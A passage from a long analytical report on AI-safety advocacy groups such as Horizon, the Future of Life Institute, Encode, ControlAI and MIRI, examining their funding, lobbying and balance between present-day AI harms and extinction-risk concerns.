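The researcher Deborah Raji feared that talk of extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. CSET's spokeswoman pointed out that some of its researchers stressed present harms.

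Nobody in the article named a bill on present harms that a fellow had delayed or weakened. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office worked mainly on biotechnology, and one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the law that subsidises American chip factories. But a fellow could influence which problems a senator's office noticed without that influence being visible in any bill.

The charge about profit concerned licences for advanced AI, which Raji thought only a few large companies could qualify for. Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of those companies. It had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to its president.

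Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that licences would burden the largest companies most and so help smaller competitors, but many experts disagreed. Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licences that June, which counts against the theory that Horizon's fellows were serving Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his investment into philanthropy. That removes the motive of personal gain, but his foundation would still have more to spend if Anthropic prospered.

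Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their funder has an interest. This is a better argument because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case even if everyone believes the judge is honest.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where the fellows came from. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy in a *Fortune* newsletter as "covertly wielding influence".

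"Covertly" is too strong, because Bordelon found much of his evidence on public websites. Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts, and Open Philanthropy published its grants and announced that fellows would help with "drafting legislation". But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had given since the first $3 million, because the figure was still changing, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy.

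Both organisations said that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. The most awkward document was one from August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also promised "ideological diversity" and said that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon's page about the programme no longer included the sentence about catastrophic risks. The document doesn't prove that anyone screened applicants, but it showed them what the funder cared about.

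Bordelon also found one request for secrecy from outside Horizon. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed members of another donor's network a proposal for licensing AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. RAND explained that the draft was not final. Even so, the public could not have commented on a plan that dozens of congressional staff had already seen.

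### Horizon since 2023

Six weeks after the article, Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. He mentioned fellows working on auditing AI for fairness and on technology in Africa. The Chronicle also named two smaller donors to Horizon, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

Tax filings have since shown where some of Horizon's money came from. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of those filings, shows $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and later recommends where it should go,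 so the filings name the charity and not the donor. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be as high as 86% if all of that $14 million was also theirs, though nothing suggests that it was.

Horizon drew further criticism, from a different side, after Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted one of its fellows, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host organisations decide what fellows do.

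In 2023 critics had feared that the fellows would protect large AI companies and distract Congress from present harms. Now the complaint was about trade with China. Many officials with no interest in extinction risk share effective altruists' view on that issue. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. In August 2026 it was still recruiting fellows to start in 2027.

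### Telling a long-term concern from a hidden agenda

An agenda is hidden when the organisation makes it hard to discover and people would act differently if they knew about it. CSER's agenda meets neither condition, because its aim is in its name. CSET's is less obvious. A Senate aide who opens one of its papers on chips sees Georgetown's name and has to look further to learn that CSET's main donor was worried about catastrophe. But the aide can check the paper's figures, whoever funded it. A fellow's advice in a private meeting gives the aide much less to check, so the fellow's background matters more.

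Salamon's test for CFAR, whether a method would work less well if people knew about it, can also be applied to Horizon. Congressional offices have been able to read about Horizon's funding since October 2023, and they have continued to accept its fellows. This suggests the programme did not depend on offices not knowing who funded it, though an office short of experts may accept free help even from a donor it distrusts.

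A donor also doesn't need to instruct fellows if the programme tends to attract people who already agree. Suppose that one in ten American AI specialists prioritises extinction risk, but half of a fellowship's applicants do, because it advertises where such people look for work. Even a committee that never asked about extinction would choose a group in which about half held that view. *2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists Horizon's programme on an effective altruism website under "AI safety & policy", although Rutgers University has also advertised the programme to its students. Both organisations could therefore be telling the truth about screening even if the fellows leaned towards the donor's concern. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows' views vary widely, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

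Four kinds of disclosure would replace most of this guesswork:

- the original donors behind every large gift, including gifts through donor-advised funds, with each donor's share of the budget
- the selection criteria for each year, and the reasons for any change
- the bills and rules that each fellow worked on, next to any investments the donors had in companies those rules would affect
- an anonymous survey, run by outsiders, of what applicants and fellows think the most important risks are, compared with fellows from similar programmes such as TechCongress

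The first three would show whether Horizon or its donors had concealed anything that mattered. The survey would show whether the fellows lean towards a focus on extinction risk and, if so, whether this comes from who applies or from how they are selected. None of this would settle whether Congress should accept privately paid staff, a question that also applies to the older fellowships run by scientific societies. Zwetsloot says he hopes the government will one day employ enough experts to make programmes like his unnecessary.

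## The Future of Life Institute: both aims under one name

The Future of Life Institute has worked on present-day problems and the risk of human extinction under one name since 2014. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, who had already co-founded CSER at Cambridge, and the machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. Some of the founders had attended CFAR's workshops. The institute was first run entirely by volunteers and now has more than 35 full-time staff.

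### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's grants

In January 2015 the institute and CSER brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), the organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from repeating remarks without the speaker's permission, so that people would talk candidly. According to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a note from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, the meeting produced an open letter signed by leaders of the field and a list of research priorities on technical, legal and economic problems. The list included both short-term questions, such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and long-term ones, such as how to keep control of a machine that improves itself.

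Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. That summer the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

The institute did not total these awards by subject, but the announcement, Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, allows a rough estimate. Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy, and four conferences and courses, including a CFAR course for AI researchers, received about $449,000 in total. That leaves about $5 million for 32 research projects, an average of $158,000 each. Three of the projects clearly concerned economics, law or weapons policy: Michael Webb's on the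 economic effects of AI, Peter Asaro's on legal liability, and Heather Roff's on human control of weapons. If each received an average grant, they cost about $474,000. A meeting on the future of work received another $69,000, and workshops on the responsible development of autonomous machines received $180,000. Together these come to about $720,000, a tenth of the money awarded.

That estimate leaves out the technical projects. Several of them dealt with systems that already existed or soon would, such as self-driving cars, so well over a tenth went to work on present-day AI. Even this first round would have been hard to divide strictly between the two aims.

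### Killer robots and the Asilomar principles

In July 2015 the institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported thousands of supporters. One reason given in the letter was that most AI researchers had no wish to build such weapons and feared they would turn the public against AI in general.

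Two years later the institute made the short film "Slaughterbots" with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist. In it, tiny drones use face recognition to find their victims and kill them with a small explosive charge. A news report quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) described the film as showing drone swarms "in the hands of unknown criminals".

The weapons campaign suited an organisation with both aims. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and human rights groups had campaigned against them since 2013, so the institute joined an existing coalition and brought AI researchers into it. A treaty would also have set a precedent for international limits on AI, but ten years after the letter there was no treaty.

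The institute held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, the site of the biologists' conference of 1975. Participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those present. Five concerned research, thirteen "ethics and values", and five "longer-term issues". The ethics principles included privacy, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The longer-term principles included planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves.

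Stix and Maas recommend this kind of agreement, in which people support the same text for different reasons. But none of the 23 principles was about discrimination, the subject that mattered most to many AI ethics researchers.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems mainly by intended use. Hiring software, for example, counted as high-risk. The proposal largely left out general-purpose models, which have no single intended use because the same model can write letters, produce code or sort job applications.

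The institute lobbied for the law to cover such models and place duties on the companies that make them. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot easily inspect or correct that model. This argument applies equally to a model that is biased against women and to one that deceives its operators, so the institute could make it to officials with either concern.

The final law, which entered into force in 2024, requires every maker of a general-purpose model to document it. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A 2025 code of practice to help companies comply lists loss of control among those risks.

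The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025), which covers the year when negotiators agreed the law, credits the institute's policy team with having "shaped crucial AI governance frameworks" in both Europe and the United States. The institute certainly raised the subject early, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made general-purpose models impossible for legislators to ignore, and many other groups lobbied too.

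The Act also bears on the dispute between Casper and Christiano about shared policy tools. One law now covers both hiring software and loss of control, as Casper would have hoped. But the rules for each are in separate chapters and require different things of different companies, which fits Christiano's view that the two problems need very different rules.

### The 2018 case that there is little trade-off

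By then the institute had published a general defence of working on both problems. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) responded to colleagues who called superintelligence a distraction from problems such as bias or unemployment. She considered whether the two kinds of work could be competing for media attention, funding or talent.

She saw competition only for media attention. Most articles about advanced AI were alarmist pieces in the style of the *Terminator* films, and they had led some researchers to dismiss the real arguments. She would have been "very happy" if the media had stopped writing about superintelligence altogether and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems. That would have ended the competition, but only because the long-term side would have given up all its coverage. The institute did nearly the opposite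 in 2023. The experiments described later test whether news about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

Krakovna argued that donors such as Musk and Open Philanthropy would not otherwise have funded work on present problems, so their gifts to long-term research took no money from it. She described "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", and noted that the institute's first grants had included some present-day issues. Her argument is plausible for the whole field in 2018 but wrong within a single grant programme. Open Philanthropy added its $1.2 million because, with only Musk's $6 million, the institute would have had to reject promising proposals. A grant for economics could therefore displace one for technical safety. The board of any organisation with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off.

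She also thought the safety field was too small to drain talent from other work, and that the two problems attract different people. Someone who cares most about social justice will probably study biased algorithms. The later count by Roytburg and Miller makes the second claim less certain, since many of the authors they studied had worked on both problems. An employer's choice of subject affects only the people who can work on either.

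Her positive argument resembles Baum's. She argued that interpretability research, which tries to find out how a system reaches its answers, helps with both present and future systems, and so does a culture in which engineers care about the effects of their work. She concluded that people who care about the safety of current AI and those who care about future AI are "natural allies". Emily Bender later used the same phrase to deny that the two groups are allies.

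### The pause letter of March 2023

In its open letter asking laboratories to pause, the institute mixed the two concerns sentence by sentence.

| Concern | Passages in the letter |
|---|---|
| Present or near-term harm | Machines filling news and social media with propaganda and untruth; automation of all jobs; marks to identify AI-made content; legal liability for harm; institutions to cope with economic and political disruption |
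| Loss of control | "Nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace people; a race to build systems that their makers cannot reliably control; tracking of powerful systems and large computing facilities; public money for safety research |
| Both | New regulators; audits and certification |

The letter's topics were balanced between mainstream concerns and existential risk, but its main demand favoured existential risk. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left every existing system running, including those already harming people. The letter did not mention discrimination.

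Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. They had written the 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that the institute cited in its first footnote. They had been calling for AI-made content to be labelled, and they welcomed the institute's proposals to do so. But they thought fear of imaginary "digital minds" drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power in a few hands.

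The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more damaging criticism. They agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the institute had chosen a speculative version of each. On jobs, for instance, it had asked about the automation of all work, when companies were already training their products on artists' pictures without paying the artists. If they were right, more sentences of the same kind about mainstream issues would not have won over the researchers who worked on those issues.

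In response, Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. In a published FAQ, the institute said that it did care about present harms, including discrimination. In April it published a policy paper recommending outside audits, liability for harm and standards for identifying AI-made content. This was a good answer to the charge of indifference, but it didn't explain how the pause itself would have helped anyone harmed by an existing system.

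No leading laboratory paused, but the letter brought the institute far more attention than its earlier work had. Most of that attention went to the danger Krakovna had wanted the media to leave alone.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". A short introduction to the call listed people's fears, from losing their jobs and freedoms to extinction. The early signatories named in the institute's *Media room* include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates.

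Four months later the institute started an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", with a very different tone. The campaign could spend up to $8 million, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The advertisements praised the hands that "built America" and warned against replacing them with machines. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, spoke for the campaign about protecting children. The press release did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

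In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. In September, world leaders discussed superintelligence at the United Nations. Anthony Aguirre, another of the founders and now the institute's chief executive, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

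The institute connects these activities by describing them as one problem. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says firmly that the institute does think about present-day issues, and lists addiction, psychological harm, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. It then describes a single path from these harms to catastrophes caused by "uncontrollable superintelligence". This account is convenient for a campaigner but only partly true. A law that stops chatbots from encouraging suicide may establish that companies are liable for what their products do, but it would not by itself slow the building of a more capable model.

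An advantage of keeping one organisation is that a viewer in Iowa who looks up the campaign's sponsor can easily find the proposed prohibition. But the campaign has its own name and website, as a separate body would, so a viewer who remembers only the advertisement may not make the connection.

### Where the money goes

Neither the institute's accounts nor its website divides spending or staff between work on present harms and work on extinction risk. The figures below show only the type of spending. The 2024 figures come from the institute's *Finances* and the 2025 figures from its audited *Financial Statements*.

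| | 2024 (unaudited) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | about $17 million | $46.2 million |
| Grants to other organisations | 49% | 58% |
| Staff | 20% | 11% |
| Media and outreach | 11% | 13% |

Media spending roughly tripled, from about $1.9 million to $5.8 million. The $8 million ceiling for "Protect What's Human" is higher than the institute's media budget for 2025, and equals about 45% of what it spent that year on programmes other than grants. If the institute spends close to that, jobs and children will probably be the largest subject of its paid advertising in 2026.

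Its other output leans towards existential risk. Of five projects that the Future of Life Institute featured during 2026, only the advertising campaign was mainly about present harms, while a joint declaration covered both concerns. The other three were the superintelligence statement, a study by Aguirre of why such systems would take power from people, and a prize for creative work on keeping the future human. The count is crude because a prize and a national campaign cost very different amounts, and the larger grants budget could change the balance either way.

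The accounts also help explain how the institute has kept both aims. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency with no conditions attached. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a page by a conservative watchdog group, values the gift at $665.8 million. In 2024 individual and new donors provided only $85,000. In 2025 more than 99% of the institute's income came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. The foundation also appears to hold part of the endowment.

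An organisation with this much money of its own does not need to please donors who want only one of its aims, or to show easily counted results every year. Its experience is therefore a poor guide for the five founders with $600,000, who would have to persuade both kinds of donor.

The institute is also less of a single organisation than it appears. Its executive director sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including Future of Life Europe and the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations. The institute shares costs with some of them. But it has never split its work on present harms and its work on extinction between separate organisations.

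### Allies and the balance of the two aims

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the best evidence that mainstream issues brought the institute allies. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against superintelligence, also endorsed it. Teachers and actors have obvious reasons to worry about jobs and children, but so many of them would be unlikely to join a body that talked only about extinction.

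However, Bannon and Rice signed the superintelligence statement before the advertising campaign began, so the long-term message could attract unlikely supporters by itself. Some allies also came for reasons unconnected with jobs or children. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026), the lobby that the atomic scientists founded, finished an 18-month project with the institute on how AI affects other global risks, including biosecurity and cybersecurity. Endorsing the declaration does not commit a union to the prohibition. There is also no sign that the institute has won over the researchers who objected in 2023, although they work on present harms.

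The long-term aim has come to dominate what the institute asks for. In 2015 it asked for research, in 2023 for a six-month pause, and by 2025 for a prohibition with no end date. Yet its language now emphasises that aim less. In an older institute podcast, the host explained its work by saying "we try to mitigate existential risks", whereas it now says it advocates for "a human future". For people who read only its 2026 advertisements, the institute has diluted its message about extinction.

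The dilution is clearer in its work on dangers other than AI. In early 2018 a staff member was advising people on how to divest from makers of nuclear weapons. It still lists nuclear weapons and biotechnology among its focus areas, but all five of its featured projects of 2026 were about AI.

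## Campaign groups that changed their mix: Encode, ControlAI and MIRI

The Future of Life Institute's wealth let it keep both aims. Three poorer groups each changed their mix of aims in a different way. Encode began with biased algorithms and added catastrophic risk. ControlAI set aside its work on deepfakes to talk to legislators about extinction. MIRI, which had mainly done technical research, turned to warning the public about extinction and did not campaign on a mainstream issue as well.

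### Encode: from bail algorithms to SB 1047

Sneha Revanur was 15 when she launched Encode Justice in July 2020 as a campaign against a single California ballot measure. Proposition 25 would have replaced cash bail with software that estimated how risky it was to release a defendant. According to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, she had read about racial bias in such software and noticed how few young people were involved in the campaign. She worked with the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, and voters rejected the measure that November. The bail-bond industry, which the measure would have put out of business, had forced the vote and paid for much of the opposition.

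Encode worked on mainstream issues for its first few years. The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* described it in 2021 as a youth digital rights group, and InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice* names the Omidyar Network, a funder founded by the creator of eBay, as its first backer. By June 2024 its vocabulary had widened. EFF (2024), a digital rights organisation allied with some of Encode's chapters, reported that it had over 1,000 student members and a mission of "AI aligned with human values", a phrase from safety research. Bias and misinformation were still among the listed problems. Revanur, the founder, had become more worried about "catastrophic" harms, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sneha Revanur*. That is a thin explanation for a large change, but it suggests that her views changed before the organisation did. The group later dropped "Justice" from its name.

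In 2024 Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. In California, a bill's sponsors include outside groups that help write and promote it. The other two sponsors were the lobbying arms of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, and of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their makers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies that could not afford their own.

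The three sponsors could agree on this text without agreeing on why it mattered, because someone with no opinion about extinction could still want to prevent a biological attack. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. Encode brought its young members and its record on mainstream issues to the coalition, but the bill dealt only with catastrophe and did not address biased algorithms, the issue Encode had become known for.

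Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in "high-risk environments" or for critical decisions. Critics of biased software also hold that the danger depends on where a system is used, so Encode, more than most groups, should have anticipated this objection, but its involvement did not protect the bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that Encode also co-sponsored, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It is Encode's most easily checked result on catastrophic risk, though Anthropic's support and a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed also helped.

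A group with both aims can face a conflict when politicians offer to advance one at the expense of the other. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 269-page draft federal law, published in 2026, that would require regular outside audits of the most advanced developers. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which might block some of their child-safety bills. The draft divided safety advocates. A group concerned only with catastrophe could reasonably accept the deal if it thought time was short, but one that also worked on children's safety would have to give up part of its own programme.

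### ControlAI: extinction, deepfakes, extinction

ControlAI's first campaign, before its work on deepfakes, concerned the AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023, so the group did not simply move from deepfakes to extinction risk. Most of the dates and results below come from ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* and *Campaign against Deepfakes*.

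| Period | Subject | Results that ControlAI claims |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | The UK summit | The summit's final text did not endorse "scaling", and the prime minister recognised AI as a major extinction risk |
| November–December 2023 | Foundation models in the EU AI Act | The Act kept special rules for the largest models |
| December 2023–June 2024 | Deepfakes | 64 UK legislators in support, a motion in the Scottish Parliament, a global coalition, draft British and American laws |
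| Since late 2024 | Superintelligence | More than 150 parliamentarians briefed and more than 100 in support |

Some of these claims are generous to ControlAI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted the statement on extinction in a speech before the summit, but he also said people should not lose sleep over the risk. Many other groups lobbied over the EU AI Act, including the Future of Life Institute. The lists of supporters are better evidence, because ControlAI publishes the names and anyone can ask the legislators whether they signed.

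ControlAI wanted a ban on deepfakes, which are AI-made voices, images or videos that a reasonable person would take for real and whose subjects never agreed to them. The ban was to cover the whole supply chain. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asked for legal liability for those who produce the technology as well as those who spread the results. This would have helped women whose faces appeared in fake pornography. It would also have established that the makers of an AI system answer for what others do with it, a principle that a campaigner against extinction would want in law. ControlAI described its partners as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". They did not need to share its view of superintelligence, and the statement to legislators concerned only deepfakes.

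By late 2024 ControlAI had gone back to campaigning on extinction risk. Policy experts had advised campaigners to raise current issues instead, and ControlAI bet that they were wrong. Its staff began writing to members of Parliament they did not know, offering to brief them. They would hardly have needed so much cold outreach if the deepfakes campaign had gained them many contacts in Parliament. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, supported both campaigns, but he had worked on nuclear dangers for years, so he is weak evidence that the deepfakes campaign led people to worry about extinction.

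The best outside assessment of this work is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, published on the EA Forum. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatures after about sixteen months, or about 94 a year. The assessment compares this with eight other British campaigns. Only two matched that rate, the People's Pledge for a referendum on the European Union and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask on climate change, and both had far more resources. It concludes that funding ControlAI's outreach is probably among the best uses of a donation for someone who takes extinction seriously.

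The Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, but ControlAI's signatures have not yet led to a similar law. The 125 signatories are also fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses of Parliament.

The statement that lawmakers signed is milder than ControlAI's own position. *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's front page in 2026, calls for a prohibition. The group's *Campaign Statement* for lawmakers reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for helping growth and public services, warns that superintelligence would compromise national security, and asks the government to keep an existing promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A legislator could sign all this while privately thinking extinction very unlikely. So ControlAI has shown that many politicians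 will sign a statement that mentions extinction, which the experts had doubted, but not that those politicians expect it to happen.

The stronger demand had less support. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. The two lists are not strictly comparable, because ControlAI spent well over a year collecting the longer one. Bills from individual members also very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

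The bill also presents the danger as a threat to national security, which is familiar to officials. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. A court could apply that definition without deciding whether human extinction was imminent. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, made the case for a ban in similar terms.

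National interest has in effect replaced deepfakes as ControlAI's companion issue. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads its British campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean official recognition of the threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. The call for investment will please ministers who dislike depending on American and Chinese models, but it is harder to reconcile with the call for recognition, because each additional country with advanced laboratories has to be persuaded to stop.

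### MIRI: the extinction case alone

MIRI began to cut back its research on making AI safe in late 2020 and turned to communications and policy in 2023, according to its end-of-year update for 2024. In a strategy post of January 2024, Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that the staff no longer believed technical work, their own or anyone else's, would succeed in time. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than the staff expected. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt had been the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had opened a Senate forum in 2023 by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

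MIRI changed its method but kept its aim, so this was not mission drift in the sense used here. Some supporters feared it would lead to drift. One reader replied to MIRI with a warning that movements seeking converts tend to end up far from their original purpose. Another expected MIRI to fail in politics and succeed only in discouraging people from technical research. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that government advisers and laboratories needed good technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

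In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Several people had advised its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, to be more diplomatic and save her credibility. She gave three reasons for declining. Many groups were already building coalitions, but nobody was making the case candidly. Audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. And MIRI was asking for so much that only the full message could persuade anyone to agree. If politicians understood only half of the danger, she thought, the usual bargaining would weaken any law until it was useless.

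This plan depends on other organisations. MIRI could leave protests, demonstrations of dangerous AI and compromise to them, and because it was a charity, it relied on groups with a different legal form for much of the lobbying. It also made one request that a cautious official might accept, which was for governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the laws and the control over computing power that would let them halt AI development later if they chose to.

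Duleba wrote that many staff at the other groups agree with MIRI in private but give a "watered-down version" in public. She offered no names or numbers. Opponents make the same claim about moderate AI groups, and it is awkward for those groups that an ally makes it too.

A group with one message also has no other work to rely on if that message is discredited. One reader of the January post pointed out that AI research might soon produce real progress on safety, or something most people would mistake for it, and that MIRI would then lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another reader replied that people should trust MIRI less if it turns out to be wrong. That reply is honest, but Encode could survive the same mistake because its work on biased algorithms would be as useful as before.

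MIRI's largest effort has been *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. MIRI (2025) reported that it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. That rank is easy to check, but it doesn't show how many copies people bought or how many readers the book convinced. Some people who already cared about the subject were unimpressed, and one replied to MIRI's fundraising appeal by quoting Clara Collier's critical review in the magazine *Asterisk*.

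The blunt message did not frighten donors away. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives these figures:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| About 350 individual donors, December 2025 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, matching those gifts | $1.6 million |
| An anonymous donor, early 2026 | $2.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10 million |

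Moskovitz, whose foundation had paid for much of the field, provided about 61% of the $16.3 million. More than half of the individual donors were new, which suggests that the book or the news had reached some new people, but together the 350 gave only a ninth of the total. MIRI can refuse to compromise partly because a few rich donors agree with it. ControlAI's page on deepfakes lists the campaign's achievements but not who paid for them.

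### The charge of being a front

Opponents of AI regulation often say that campaigns about children or bias are fronts for rich donors who fear extinction. During the fight over SB 1047, they emphasized the Center for AI Safety's grants from Open Philanthropy. In October 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #189* that the main strategy of the safety groups' opponents seemed to be personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety, and that effective altruism was still the main target. He sides with the safety groups, but the earlier attacks on the Horizon fellowships followed the same pattern.

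Encode's early history is evidence against the charge. A schoolgirl started the group to fight a bail algorithm, nearly four years before it sponsored a bill on catastrophic risk, and its first known funder was interested in technology and society in general. InfluenceWatch, which is hostile to Encode, instead describes it as a group with "left-leaning" money that wants to censor algorithms. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode to find out whether Musk was behind the group, which had filed a brief against OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk had not funded it and that OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics.

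The charge fits ControlAI's deepfakes campaign better, since ControlAI was worried about extinction first. But it had said so publicly only weeks before, so any partner who looked it up would have found out. Nobody seems to have asked the partner organisations whether fewer of them would have joined if ControlAI had told them directly. ControlAI has since responded by putting extinction in its headline, and MIRI's answer is similar. Duleba accepted that officials might stop inviting MIRI, but thought the risk worth taking to keep a reputation for having "a clear and uncomplicated agenda".

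The best-documented front group in this field belonged to OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a set of policies without telling them that OpenAI's lawyers had founded the coalition and OpenAI was funding it. The policies closely resembled a California proposal that OpenAI had backed. At least two groups withdrew when they learned of OpenAI's role. The coalition meets both conditions for a hidden agenda, because the connection was hard to discover and people acted differently once they knew. It also makes it harder for honest groups with two aims to win trust, since a parents' organisation that has been fooled once will question the next coalition more closely.

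### Loss of control in the politics of 2026

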